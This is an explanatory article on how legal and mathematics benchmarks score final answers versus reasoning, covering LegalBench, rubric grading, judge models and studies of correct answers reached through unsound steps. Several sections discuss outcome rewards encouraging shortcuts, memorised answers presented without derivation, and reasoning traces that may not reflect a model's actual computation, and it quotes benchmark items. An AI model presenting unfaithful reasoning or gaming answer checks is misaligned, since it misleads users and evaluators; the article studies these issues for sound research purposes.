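# Correct answers and faulty reasoning: how legal and other benchmarks score the reasoning process

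## What it means to score an answer or the reasoning behind it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. For each question, the benchmark's makers record the answer they accept as correct (the gold answer). Most benchmarks use outcome scoring, which gives a model credit whenever its final answer matches the gold answer. Process scoring grades the steps of the reasoning, its premises, or how much of the required analysis it covers, with or without the final answer. The same response can pass under one method and fail under the other, which is important in law because a court usually has to give reasons for its decision.

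*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a response that gives the expected answer but cites the wrong article of law. A man who has paid child support discovers that the child is not his and asks whether he can reclaim the money. The model says yes, cites Article 985 of China's Civil Code, and gives an explanation based on that article that reads well. According to Yang and colleagues, Article 985 does not apply and the claim rests on Article 122. They attribute the mistake to keyword matching: the question concerns what lawyers call unjust enrichment, and the model chose an article with that label.

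The two provisions are closely related. In the English translation at China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, Article 122 gives a right to restitution to anyone who suffers a loss because another person gained unjustly and without legal cause. Article 985, which opens the code's later chapter on unjust enrichment, grants much the same right in that translation, unless the payer was performing a moral obligation, was paying a debt early, or knew that there was no debt. A lawyer might well dispute that Article 985 is the wrong provision. On the researchers' reading, though, the response reaches a correct conclusion without a valid legal basis, and a program that checks only whether its "yes" matches the reference answer marks it correct.

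### Why most benchmarks grade only the answer

Current models usually write out their steps before or alongside the final answer. That text is the reasoning trace. Outcome scoring ignores it, as the formula for accuracy makes plain:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\}$$

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢ is the model's final answer to question i, and yᵢ is the gold answer. The term in the sum is 1 when the two match and 0 when they do not, and the formula does not include the trace.

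*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that most widely used benchmarks score only the final answer. It explains that this method is simple and objective and makes models easy to compare, but calls final answers a weak proxy for the reasoning behind them. Developers also use this kind of check to train models, rewarding each correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such rewards as cheap and easy to scale wherever a program can verify the result. However, a single mark at the end does not show which step caused the success or failure.

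Grading prose is also much less repeatable than checking answers against a key, which gives identical answers the same score every time. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, cites a 2024 study by Hufeld in which different examiners gave identical exam answers markedly different marks. If trained examiners differ this way when marking students, a model's score on an essay question depends partly on who marks it.

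The usual remedy is a rubric, a list of separate criteria that a grader checks the response against. A criterion might require the response to name the governing statute or address a particular defense. Judging each criterion separately leaves less room for taste than giving one overall mark. Because experts are expensive, benchmark makers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's work, to apply the rubric. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* that expert-written rubrics are hard to extend to large datasets, and that a model that struggles with legal reasoning may be a poor judge of it.

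Detailed rubrics remain fairly rare in law. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, compares nine legal benchmarks, including itself, and only two have detailed rubrics.

A rubric also leaves open how to combine the criteria, and that choice can greatly change the score. The legal AI company Harvey has published a set of tasks in which a model must produce legal documents from a folder of files, with criteria specific to each task. Two judge models check every criterion, a task passes only if all of its criteria do, and the final score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Vals AI, an independent testing company, runs a leaderboard called *HLAB-Vals-1.1* with Harvey's unpublished tasks. The leading model in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria and passed 27.1% of the tasks. A gap this large can arise when tasks have many criteria. If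 a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, it would pass a task with 35 criteria about 27% of the time.

A rubric tests reasoning only if its criteria mention premises and inferences. Criteria can also be limited to the contents of the finished document, leaving aside how the model arrived at them.

### Statutes, precedents and the order of a legal argument

Legal rules come mainly from statutes and precedents. A statute is a written law passed by a legislature. China's Civil Code, for example, is a very large statute divided into numbered articles. A precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts follow, or must at least consider, in similar disputes. Precedents make up much of the law in common-law countries such as the United States and England, while lawyers in civil-law countries such as China and Germany normally start from the code.

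Rules also vary by place, and California's may differ from New York's, so a statute can be genuine, in force and accurately quoted, and still not apply to the case. An applicable premise must be real and also govern the case at hand. For each question, benchmarks that check citations record a gold authority, which is the statute or precedent that their makers consider correct.

American law students learn to set out an analysis in a fixed order: issue, rule, application, conclusion (IRAC). *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an invented case in which a woman named Amy sues a company called BusinessMart in federal court. BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, a power known as diversity jurisdiction, so the court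 has to decide where BusinessMart is a citizen.

- **Issue:** where is BusinessMart's principal place of business?
- **Rule:** in a precedent from 2010, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, the Supreme Court held that the phrase means the place where a company's senior officers direct and control its activities.
- **Application:** the chief executive and the board are senior officers of this kind, and they work in California.
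- **Conclusion:** the principal place of business is California.

A student who wrote "California, because that is where the company has the most office space" would reach the same conclusion by applying a rule that does not exist, and an examiner who reads only the conclusion cannot tell the two students apart.

IRAC is an American teaching device, and Hu and colleagues caution that it fits common-law systems more naturally than civil-law ones. German lawyers use a method called subsumption, in which they test the facts against each condition in a written norm. Under either method, readers expect to see the rule and its application, and would not accept a result alone as legal analysis.

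### LegalBench, which scores both

LegalBench is among the best-known tests of legal reasoning in AI. Legal professionals wrote or contributed many of its 162 tasks, and the great majority use outcome scoring. Of these 162 tasks, 112 require a choice between two answers, 35 are multiple-choice, 8 involve sorting texts into several classes, and only 7 require a free-form answer.

When a question has only two possible answers, a model can often be right by luck. Guha and colleagues guard against one form of this by using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on the "yes" items and the accuracy on the "no" items. If the gold answer is "no" for 90 out of 100 contract clauses, a model that always says "no" has a plain accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the average of 100% and 0%. A small open model, Incite-Base, did give the same answer to every item on nine tasks.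 Balanced accuracy does not detect whether a model reached the right answers by bad arguments.

For one group of tasks the researchers therefore scored the models in two ways. In what they call rule-conclusion, the model applies a rule to a set of facts and only the predicted outcome counts. In rule-application the tasks are the same, but the prompt also tells the model to explain itself, and a grader with legal training marks the explanation by hand against a written answer guide. The grader gives two marks:

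- **Correctness** requires that the explanation contain no error. The grader looks for misstatements of the rule or the facts, a wrong legal outcome, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. One model asserted that a man was domiciled in Louisiana when the facts placed only his bike shop there. Others treated $50,000 as more than $75,000.
- **Analysis** requires that the explanation draw the relevant inferences from the facts and show how they lead to the conclusion.

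The second mark exists because an explanation can avoid every error by saying very little. In one task, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must decide whether the contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a body of American commercial law that governs sales of goods, or under the common law of contracts. An explanation that restates the facts, the rule and the right outcome is correct but contains no analysis. It earns both marks if it also says that a bike is a good, which is a small step but the only legal reasoning the question calls for.

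Guha and colleagues graded explanations from three large commercial models of 2023:

| Model | Outcome score | Correctness of explanation | Analysis in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 have nearly the same outcome scores, but their analysis scores differ by almost 15 points. All three models score lower on correctness than on outcomes, by about 8 points for GPT-4 and 18 to 20 for the other two. Because an explanation with a wrong outcome already fails on correctness, this gap hints at how many right answers rest on a mistake. It is only a rough indication, because the outcome scores and the explanations came from different prompts, the grader saw only a sample of some tasks, and balanced accuracy is not a simple percentage of right answers.

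Individual responses are better evidence that the problem exists. In one item, Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. Diversity jurisdiction requires that the parties come from different states and that more than $75,000 be at stake, so the federal court has no jurisdiction over a claim this small. GPT-3.5 correctly concluded that the court had no jurisdiction, but it also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which reverses the rule. The grader marked the explanation incorrect, though the response would have received full credit if scored only against an answer key.

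This is a correct but unsound answer, meaning that the final answer is right but the model reached it through at least one step or premise that does not hold. Many researchers call this a false positive. This example is milder than the child-support response because the amount at stake was enough to settle Sophia's case without the false step, while the other response has no legal ground without Article 985.

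Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy, cost and response time, but has no column for explanations. On October 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in first place with 88.56%, and the top 38 models were within 4.5 points of one another. Apart from the answer guide for rule-application, the LegalBench dataset contains little that could be used to grade a model's reasoning. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) included 15 LegalBench tasks in its own test but left the field for explanations empty, because the source supplies final answers without step-by-step reasoning.

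Even the hand-graded part of LegalBench doesn't test a full legal argument. Each LegalBench task tests a single type of reasoning, whereas a law student in an exam has to find the issue in a set of facts, recall the rule and apply it to those facts, with each step building on the last. The benchmark also includes only questions with one objectively correct answer, leaving out those on which reasonable lawyers differ.

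### Three separate questions

A grader can tell whether a model's answer is right just by comparing it with the gold answer, provided the gold answer is correct.

Whether the written reasoning is sound is a separate question from whether the answer is correct. Reasoning is sound if its premises are true and applicable and its steps follow from them. To judge this, a grader has to read the reasoning and either know the law or have a rubric written by someone who does.

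One can also ask whether that reasoning produced the answer. A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its conclusion, and even a careful reading of the trace cannot establish this. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that very different procedures can produce the same correct answer, so the answer does not identify the procedure behind it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* likewise cautions that a model's displayed rationale need not represent the computation inside it.

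In the child-support case, the answer is right, but the reasoning is unsound on the researchers' view of the law. Their explanation, that the model chose Article 985 and then argued from it, is plausible. But the model may equally have settled on "yes" first and then looked for an article to support it, and either process could produce the same text. Even a flawless argument from Article 122 might not be the reason the model said "yes", because it could have remembered the answer from its training data.

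## How wrong steps can lead to a correct answer, and how often they do

Most counts of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning, like GPT-3.5's answer in the case of Sophia and Ava, come from mathematics. This is because a program can check the final answers, and the rules for a valid step are strict enough that trained readers can usually identify the step that fails.

### How the answer survives a bad step

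The simplest way to be right without a reason is to guess. A model that chooses at random between 384, 391, 396 and 402 for 17 × 23 has a one in four chance of being right. Eliminating options can be good reasoning. Since 7 × 3 is 21, the product must end in 1, so 391 must be the answer if one of the options is correct. If the model instead rejects the other three because they look too round, it still arrives at 391, but its reasoning doesn't support that choice.

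When a question has no answer options, the faults behind a correct answer can be subtler. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted these faults into six categories. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward for correct final answers only, then had it answer 170 competition problems four times each. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training read the 680 responses to find correct answers with faulty solutions.

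| Category | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution is x = 2, so no harm follows | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, sees that n² + n is even each time, and declares it even for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no derivation | 21 |
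| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value | 15 |

Outcome irrelevance also covers errors that cancel each other out. For example, a model might add an extra denominator to a formula and leave it out a few lines later, so the final value is still correct.

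A competition's answer format can also hide errors. For some problems, the solution is a fraction but the required answer is the sum of its numerator and denominator, so that the answer is a whole number. If the correct probability is 7/22, the expected answer is 29, but a model that wrongly calculates 9/20 also answers 29.

A longer example shows that a badly flawed method can still give the correct answer. A point in the plane is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, and then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of this process it is at (−7, −1), and the problem is to find where it started. The model should have undone all six rounds, but it counted each of the three movements as a round. It therefore undid only two rounds and found the position after the fourth. Its solution never mentions that every two rounds return the point to where it was. Because of this repetition, the position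 after the fourth round is the same as the starting position, and the model's answer of (−7, −1) is correct.

One response can contain several of these faults, as in a solution printed by Mang and colleagues that gets full credit under outcome scoring. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy a certain equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then tries f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the gold answer, without explaining where this pair came from. It checks the equation only for n = 1 and concludes that it holds for every n. It then argues that no other pair works, but treats f²(n), which in this problem means applying f twice, as n squared.

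Mang and colleagues tested whether a model that states a value without deriving it might be remembering the answer. They made the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning, and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced miracle steps, against 63% for those with other kinds of fault. Some of the problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different numbers chosen at random would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The researchers think the model had seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers but not the derivations. They acknowledge that the link is a correlation. Having the answer among 64 candidates is also a loose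 test of memory.

### Which faults should count

Whether a response counts as unsound can depend on the marking rules. Current models often write down a mistake, notice it and correct it. Mang and colleagues told their judge model to ignore such slips, such as when a solution writes 1 + 1 = 3 and immediately changes it to 2. This seems right, since the model's final argument does not contain the false step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gave annotators a stricter rule, which defined a major mistake as any step in which "the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Taken literally, the first half of that rule covers a slip even if the model corrects it in the next line.

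Skipped steps are harder to judge. Few readers would object to a solution that goes straight from 2x + 6 = 10 to x = 2. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues counted a jump as an error only if it left out essential steps, as when a model answered an AIME problem without showing any calculation. But which steps are essential depends on the reader. Mang and colleagues found the solutions of one OpenAI model, o4-mini, so terse that they were sometimes hard to assess, and suspect that this raised its error count.

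A solution can contain an error that does not affect its answer. Mang and colleagues also print a second solution to the problem of the moving point, from a differently trained version of the model. It derives the rule correctly, shows that two rounds bring the point back, and gives the right answer for the right reason. It then adds an unnecessary check that gives (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Mang and colleagues list this as a false positive, although the mistake lies outside the argument for the answer and a reader could fairly call that argument sound. Wang and colleagues let their annotators overlook minor errors that did not affect the result.

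In an odder case, Uesato and colleagues counted a solution as faulty because its sentences are false, even though its sums are right. In the problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2, but it also wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". Counting this as faulty is sensible if a pupil is trying to learn from the explanation, though someone who only wants to know whether the calculation supports the answer might accept it.

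These choices make it risky to compare rates across studies. Dropping outcome irrelevance alone would remove 15 of the 131 faults that Mang and colleagues counted, or 11%.

### How much guessing alone would produce

Some correct but unsound answers are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a model reasons soundly on a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest, with success rate g. It answers s + (1 − s)g of the questions correctly, and (1 − s)g of the total are lucky guesses. The unsound share of its correct answers is therefore

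$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

Take 100 questions with four options each and s = 0.6. The model answers 60 soundly and guesses on 40, getting 10 of those right. Of its 70 correct answers, 10 are unsound, which is 14%. If the questions are yes/no, it guesses 20 right, and 20 of its 80 correct answers are unsound, or 25%. The share rises quickly as the model gets weaker:

| Share reasoned soundly | Four options | Yes/no |
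|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 5% |
| 60% | 14% | 25% |
| 30% | 37% | 54% |

If sound reasoning always leads to the correct answer and faulty reasoning does so with probability g, a model that scores a on the test reasoned soundly on a share (a − g)/(1 − g) of the questions. On yes/no questions, where g is 50%, a score of 80% corresponds to sound reasoning on 60% of them.

All this depends on the strong assumptions that sound reasoning always leads to the gold answer, that each response is either wholly sound or a pure guess, and that guesses are right at the rate of blind chance. The first fails if the answer key has mistakes. Models also often rule out a bad option or two, which raises g. A question built around a popular misconception can push g below chance, because faulty reasoning then leads to the wrong option.

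Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use a more flexible set-up. Sound reasoning gives the right answer with probability α, which may be less than 1, and unsound reasoning gives it with probability β, which may be far from chance. The unsound share of correct answers becomes

$$\frac{(1-s)\,\beta}{s\,\alpha+(1-s)\,\beta}$$

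With α = 1 and β = g, this is the earlier formula. The difference between the two formulas matters for questions without answer options. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, so if s = 0.6 and unsound reasoning did no better than guessing, fewer than 0.1% of correct answers would come from unsound reasoning. A higher rate means that the unsound responses contain real information about the answer, whether from memory, from a pattern in a few cases or from a nearly correct method.

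### What human markers found

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They trained some versions only on whether final answers were right and others on solutions written by people. Each version produced 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to predict whether a solution is correct. For each version, human raters then read selected solutions with correct final answers, one for each of 200 problems, and looked for errors in the steps.

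| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Errors among correct answers (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Written solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Written solutions, then the reward model's scores | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |

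The models in the top two rows are nearly equal on final answers, but the one trained on final answers made reasoning errors in almost twice as many of its correct solutions. These error rates are uncertain because the raters sometimes disagreed. The low end of each range counts an error only if both raters saw one, and the high end counts it if either did. For the model in the top row, the range is 7.9% to 31.7%, so the raters disagreed about nearly a quarter of the solutions. The results also come from a 2022 model on easy problems and are now mainly of historical interest.

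Models reach correct answers through faulty reasoning much more often on competition problems. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues collected solutions from two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with rewards for correct answers. Graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in three rounds, each with a different annotator. Of 146 problems that asked for a definite answer, the models got 117 right. The annotators judged 58 of those 117 solutions (49.6%) sound.

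These counts give β, the rate at which unsound reasoning still reached the right answer. Of the 146 solutions, 88 were unsound, and 59 of those 88 ended in the correct answer. β is therefore 67%, far higher than blind guessing could achieve on open questions.

The result was worst on the hardest problems, those from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where the models gave 13 correct answers out of 31, none with sound reasoning. An olympiad answer is often easier to find than to justify. The problem about pairs of functions has a very simple solution that a contestant might try early on, and most of the work is proving that there is no other. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from what came before, so a solution that found the answer but skipped this proof failed. Guessing accounted for 34% of the faulty solutions in their dataset and logical fallacies for 60%.

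This study's introduction states that 57.7% of the solutions to problems from OpenMathReasoning, a dataset used in training, contain flaws. But according to its results table, 57.7% of the correct answers to those problems had *sound* reasoning, which matches the table's counts (30 of 52).

Wang and colleagues tested whether models still reach correct answers through unsound reasoning when they make many attempts and a reward model picks the best. They used six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math families, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with up to 256 attempts per problem, and people checked the chosen solutions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts, but the gap between the automatic and human scores did not close, and it was wider on harder problems. Specialization mattered more than size. On AIME problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical model had a lower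 rate of unsound correct answers than the general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

The gap was widest for Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer, so more attempts mean more chances for a lucky guess. A model that guesses the right answer to a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256. Even a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would be credited with solving about 23% of AIME problems in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024.

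To check their judge model, Mang and colleagues collected human marks for 859 correct answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B. Unsound answers were again least common on the easiest problems. People found 14% of the correct answers unsound on MATH500, the easiest of the four sets, compared with 41% on AIME, 45% on the American Mathematics Competitions and 53% on OlympiadBench.

### Rubric rewards, and the leading models of 2025

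Mang and colleagues also tried to remove the fault through training. For each training problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for known kinds of error. It might require the solver to check that a denominator is not zero or to link each step to the one before. A small model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, and the researchers trained a second Qwen3-4B on those scores instead of final answers.

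With Gemini as the judge, miracle steps fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Outcome irrelevance rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions having more places for harmless errors. The share of AIME problems for which Gemini accepted at least one of 1,024 solutions as both correct and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

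The difference between the models was smaller when people marked the solutions. They judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of 403 correct answers (38%) from the model trained on final answers, and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the model trained on rubrics. Rubric training produced more sound solutions (304 against 251) but almost the same number of unsound ones.

Several things may explain the difference. The figures for miracle steps are counts of cases rather than rates. They also leave out every solution to which Gemini had given a perfect rubric score, because a rubric reward could not have helped there, and this filter probably favors the model that learned to satisfy rubrics. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the outcome. The researchers found no sign that it preferred the rubric-trained model, but people accepted about a quarter of the solutions it flagged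 as unsound. The rubric scores also missed some faults. In a separate test, 17.6% of the solutions with correct answers and a full 10 points still had unsound reasoning.

In September 2025, Mang and colleagues tested four stronger models to see whether they had the same weakness. Each model had one attempt at each of 32 problems, and the researchers marked the results by hand. The solutions were unsound for 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. One problem asks for the length of a segment in a figure where four corners of two rectangles lie on a line. All four models overlooked that the corners could come in different orders.

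The researchers chose these 32 problems because every correct answer their own small model gave to them rested on unsound reasoning. The problems are therefore unusually likely to provoke this fault, so these rates are not general error rates. GPT-5's 14% is also based on only 29 answers, and its true rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 30%.

They are also the most recent of these counts for leading commercial models, which have changed a great deal since. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that every researcher it interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially on small open models, may not apply to the latest systems. By then a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the counts on the full reasoning of such models, because OpenAI,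 Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces. Markers can still check the solution that a model presents, as Mang and colleagues did. Formal proofs avoid the problem, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a computer checks every step, though translating a question into formal language is often difficult.

### Whether rewarding only the answer causes the fault

Guo and colleagues blame the way their two models were trained. They argue that rewarding only correct answers strongly encourages a model to take shortcuts. Their data cannot establish this, because they tested no models that were trained differently. Testing the claim would require at least comparing models that differ only in their training.

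Wen and colleagues argue the opposite, that rewarding answers improves reasoning without anyone checking the steps. Their proof concerns a common training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for a response is called its advantage:

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

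Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does (α > β), and the group is large, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

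The first is positive and the second negative, so sound reasoning should become more common.

Suppose that 30% of responses are sound, and that sound responses are correct 90% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. Then μ is 0.55 and σ is about 0.50. Sound responses have an average advantage of about +0.7 and unsound ones about −0.3. Unsound responses produce 51% of the correct answers. If training raises the share of sound responses to 60% and nothing else changes, that figure falls to 23%.

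In the same example, an unsound response that happens to be right receives an advantage of +0.9, the same as a sound response that is right, which is what critics of outcome rewards worry about. Training favors sound reasoning only because it reaches the right answer more often, and this effect weakens as β approaches α. In the data of Guo and colleagues, β was about 0.67. Even blind guessing gives 0.5 on yes/no questions, which include many legal ones. Wen and colleagues accept that α > β may not always hold. A model may have learned a mistaken bias that tends to produce the right answer, and training would then strengthen that bias.

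The signal also disappears when every response in a group is right, because all the rewards are then equal and don't separate sound solutions from lucky ones. This fits what Wen and colleagues saw when they trained their own model from Qwen2.5-32B. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps of training. But after 180 steps, accuracy on the easier questions was close to 100%, while a substantial fraction of the responses still had flawed reasoning.

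Wen and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a published version that had gone through outcome training. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model was clearly better at producing solutions with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, however many attempts each model was allowed. The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems. All these results depend on a judge model with 8 billion parameters, whose judgments they checked by hand only on selected cases.

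Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compare a model before and after outcome training and find that its reasoning improves. Uesato and colleagues compare outcome training with training on written solutions and find that outcome training leaves more reasoning errors. They also ran a test closer to that of Wen and colleagues, adding outcome training to a model that had already learned from written solutions. The share of its correct answers with reasoning errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. On this evidence, outcome training does not generally create unsound reasoning, but it removes less of it than training based on the steps.

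Reasoning errors also depend on how training uses the final answers. The reward model behind most of the lower error rates in 2022 had learned only from final answers, yet its judgments of individual steps agreed with human judgments 85% of the time and with the final outcomes only 77% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model on these scores instead of directly on right and wrong answers, the share of its correct answers that came from faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. In other fields a bad step may not harm the result, or may even help it, and rewarding results would then do less to improve the reasoning.

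Later work shows that outcome rewards can fail to help small models with problems they rarely solve. For *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), Chen, He and Zhao trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and tracked the problems that each initially solved less than 10% of the time. Between 17% and 30% of these problems stayed below 10% throughout training, although the models occasionally solved them and received the reward. Including more correct responses in each round of training did not help. Many of those responses contained incoherent or false steps, which suggests that the models had little good reasoning to build on. The reward failed to repair this bad reasoning, but the study does not prove that the reward caused it. A theoretical paper, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), shows that outcome training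 can fail to teach even simple combinations of steps if the model starts out too weak.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two other properties of the trace. After training, the model's answer depended less on the trace on 19 kinds of puzzle, and a second model was less able to determine the answer from the trace alone on 17. Both properties improved reliably only on puzzles where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Neither property measures whether the steps are valid, but a grader has little to check when a trace leaves out the working. Yu and colleagues largely prevented the decline by either first training the model on a small set of good solutions or adding a reward for the two properties.

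In a 2025 experiment described by Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University trained a model only on correct traces. The model still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution.

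## Correct legal answers that rest on the wrong law

Unlike an algebraic identity, which holds in every problem, a legal rule applies only in certain places, at certain times and to certain parties. A correct legal answer can therefore be unsound even when its logic is valid, because it relies on a rule that doesn't apply, as in the child-support response.

### What makes a legal premise applicable

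Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks should check each legal claim for "warrant", a relation between the claim, the authority offered for it and the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the proceedings. A legal premise is applicable in this sense only if the authority behind it meets five conditions. Each example in the table, adapted from their paper, fails one of these conditions, though an invented case can hardly meet the other four.

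| Condition | An authority that fails it |
|---|---|
| It exists | The court decisions that ChatGPT invented and lawyers filed in *Mata v. Avianca*, for which a New York court sanctioned them in 2023 |
| It applies in the legal context | A California housing statute, cited to a tenant in British Columbia |
| It is current | *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, cited in 2026 as the controlling test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022 |
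| It has the status claimed for it | A dissenting judge's opinion, presented as the decision of the court |
| It supports the claim | Bankruptcy Rule 8002, which sets a deadline for appeals, cited as proof that a court has no power to hear a late one |

An authority can come from the right legal system and still not apply. In the paper's main example, someone who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure gives 30 days in an ordinary civil case, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Answering "yes" and citing the 30-day rule is therefore wrong, even though the rule is real, current and from the right courts.

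A small change to the question hides the mistake. If the user asks whether an appeal filed on day 20 is in time, the 30-day rule leads to the correct answer, "yes". Checking it against an answer key does not reveal that the model applied the wrong rule. The error appears only when another user asks about day 45 and the model wrongly answers that the appeal is too late.

Taranukhin and Shwartz would apply the test to every consequential claim, meaning any statement whose truth could affect what the user does. Errors about deadlines or custody matter more than errors in background remarks, so they weight each claim c by the harm it could cause, w(c):

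$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\sum_c w(c)\,\mathbf{1}\{c \text{ is unsupported, overbroad or out of scope}\}}{\sum_c w(c)}$$

Benchmark designers choose how much weight each claim gets. If a background remark has weight 1 and a deadline has weight 3, an answer with three sound remarks and one wrong deadline has an error rate of 25% by simple count and 50% by weight (3 out of 6). A claim can also have warrant without being a winning argument. For example, a lawyer may ask a court to change the law, as long as the request describes the current law accurately and discloses the authorities against it.

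To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts and three answers to each. One answer stated a default rule and cited a real source, one refused to help, and one gave only as much as the law supported. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. All six default answers cited sources that existed and were on topic, but five failed on warrant. The sixth answered a version of the appeal question in which the opponent was a private company, where 30 days is right. The refusals contained no unwarranted claims, but the researchers marked all six inadequate because they withheld help that the law would have supported.

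The pilot cannot show how common the problem is, because it tested no actual model and its answers were written to pass or fail in particular ways. It also provides little evidence about correct answers, since at least two of the five failures, on the Veterans Affairs appeal and on *Casey*, are wrong answers that ordinary outcome scoring would catch. The pilot does show that checking whether a source is real and relevant is not enough.

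### When the law has changed

Courts often have to judge past events by the rules of the time rather than current law. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) uses 100 multiple-choice questions on Korean law to test whether models can tell which rules apply. Each question summarizes a real judgment and describes a change in the law. The model has to choose when the act and the trial would have to take place for a court to reach a similar conclusion. Both dates can matter. For example, if someone commits an act before a constitutional ruling and stands trial after it, the court may dismiss the prosecution instead of deciding on guilt.

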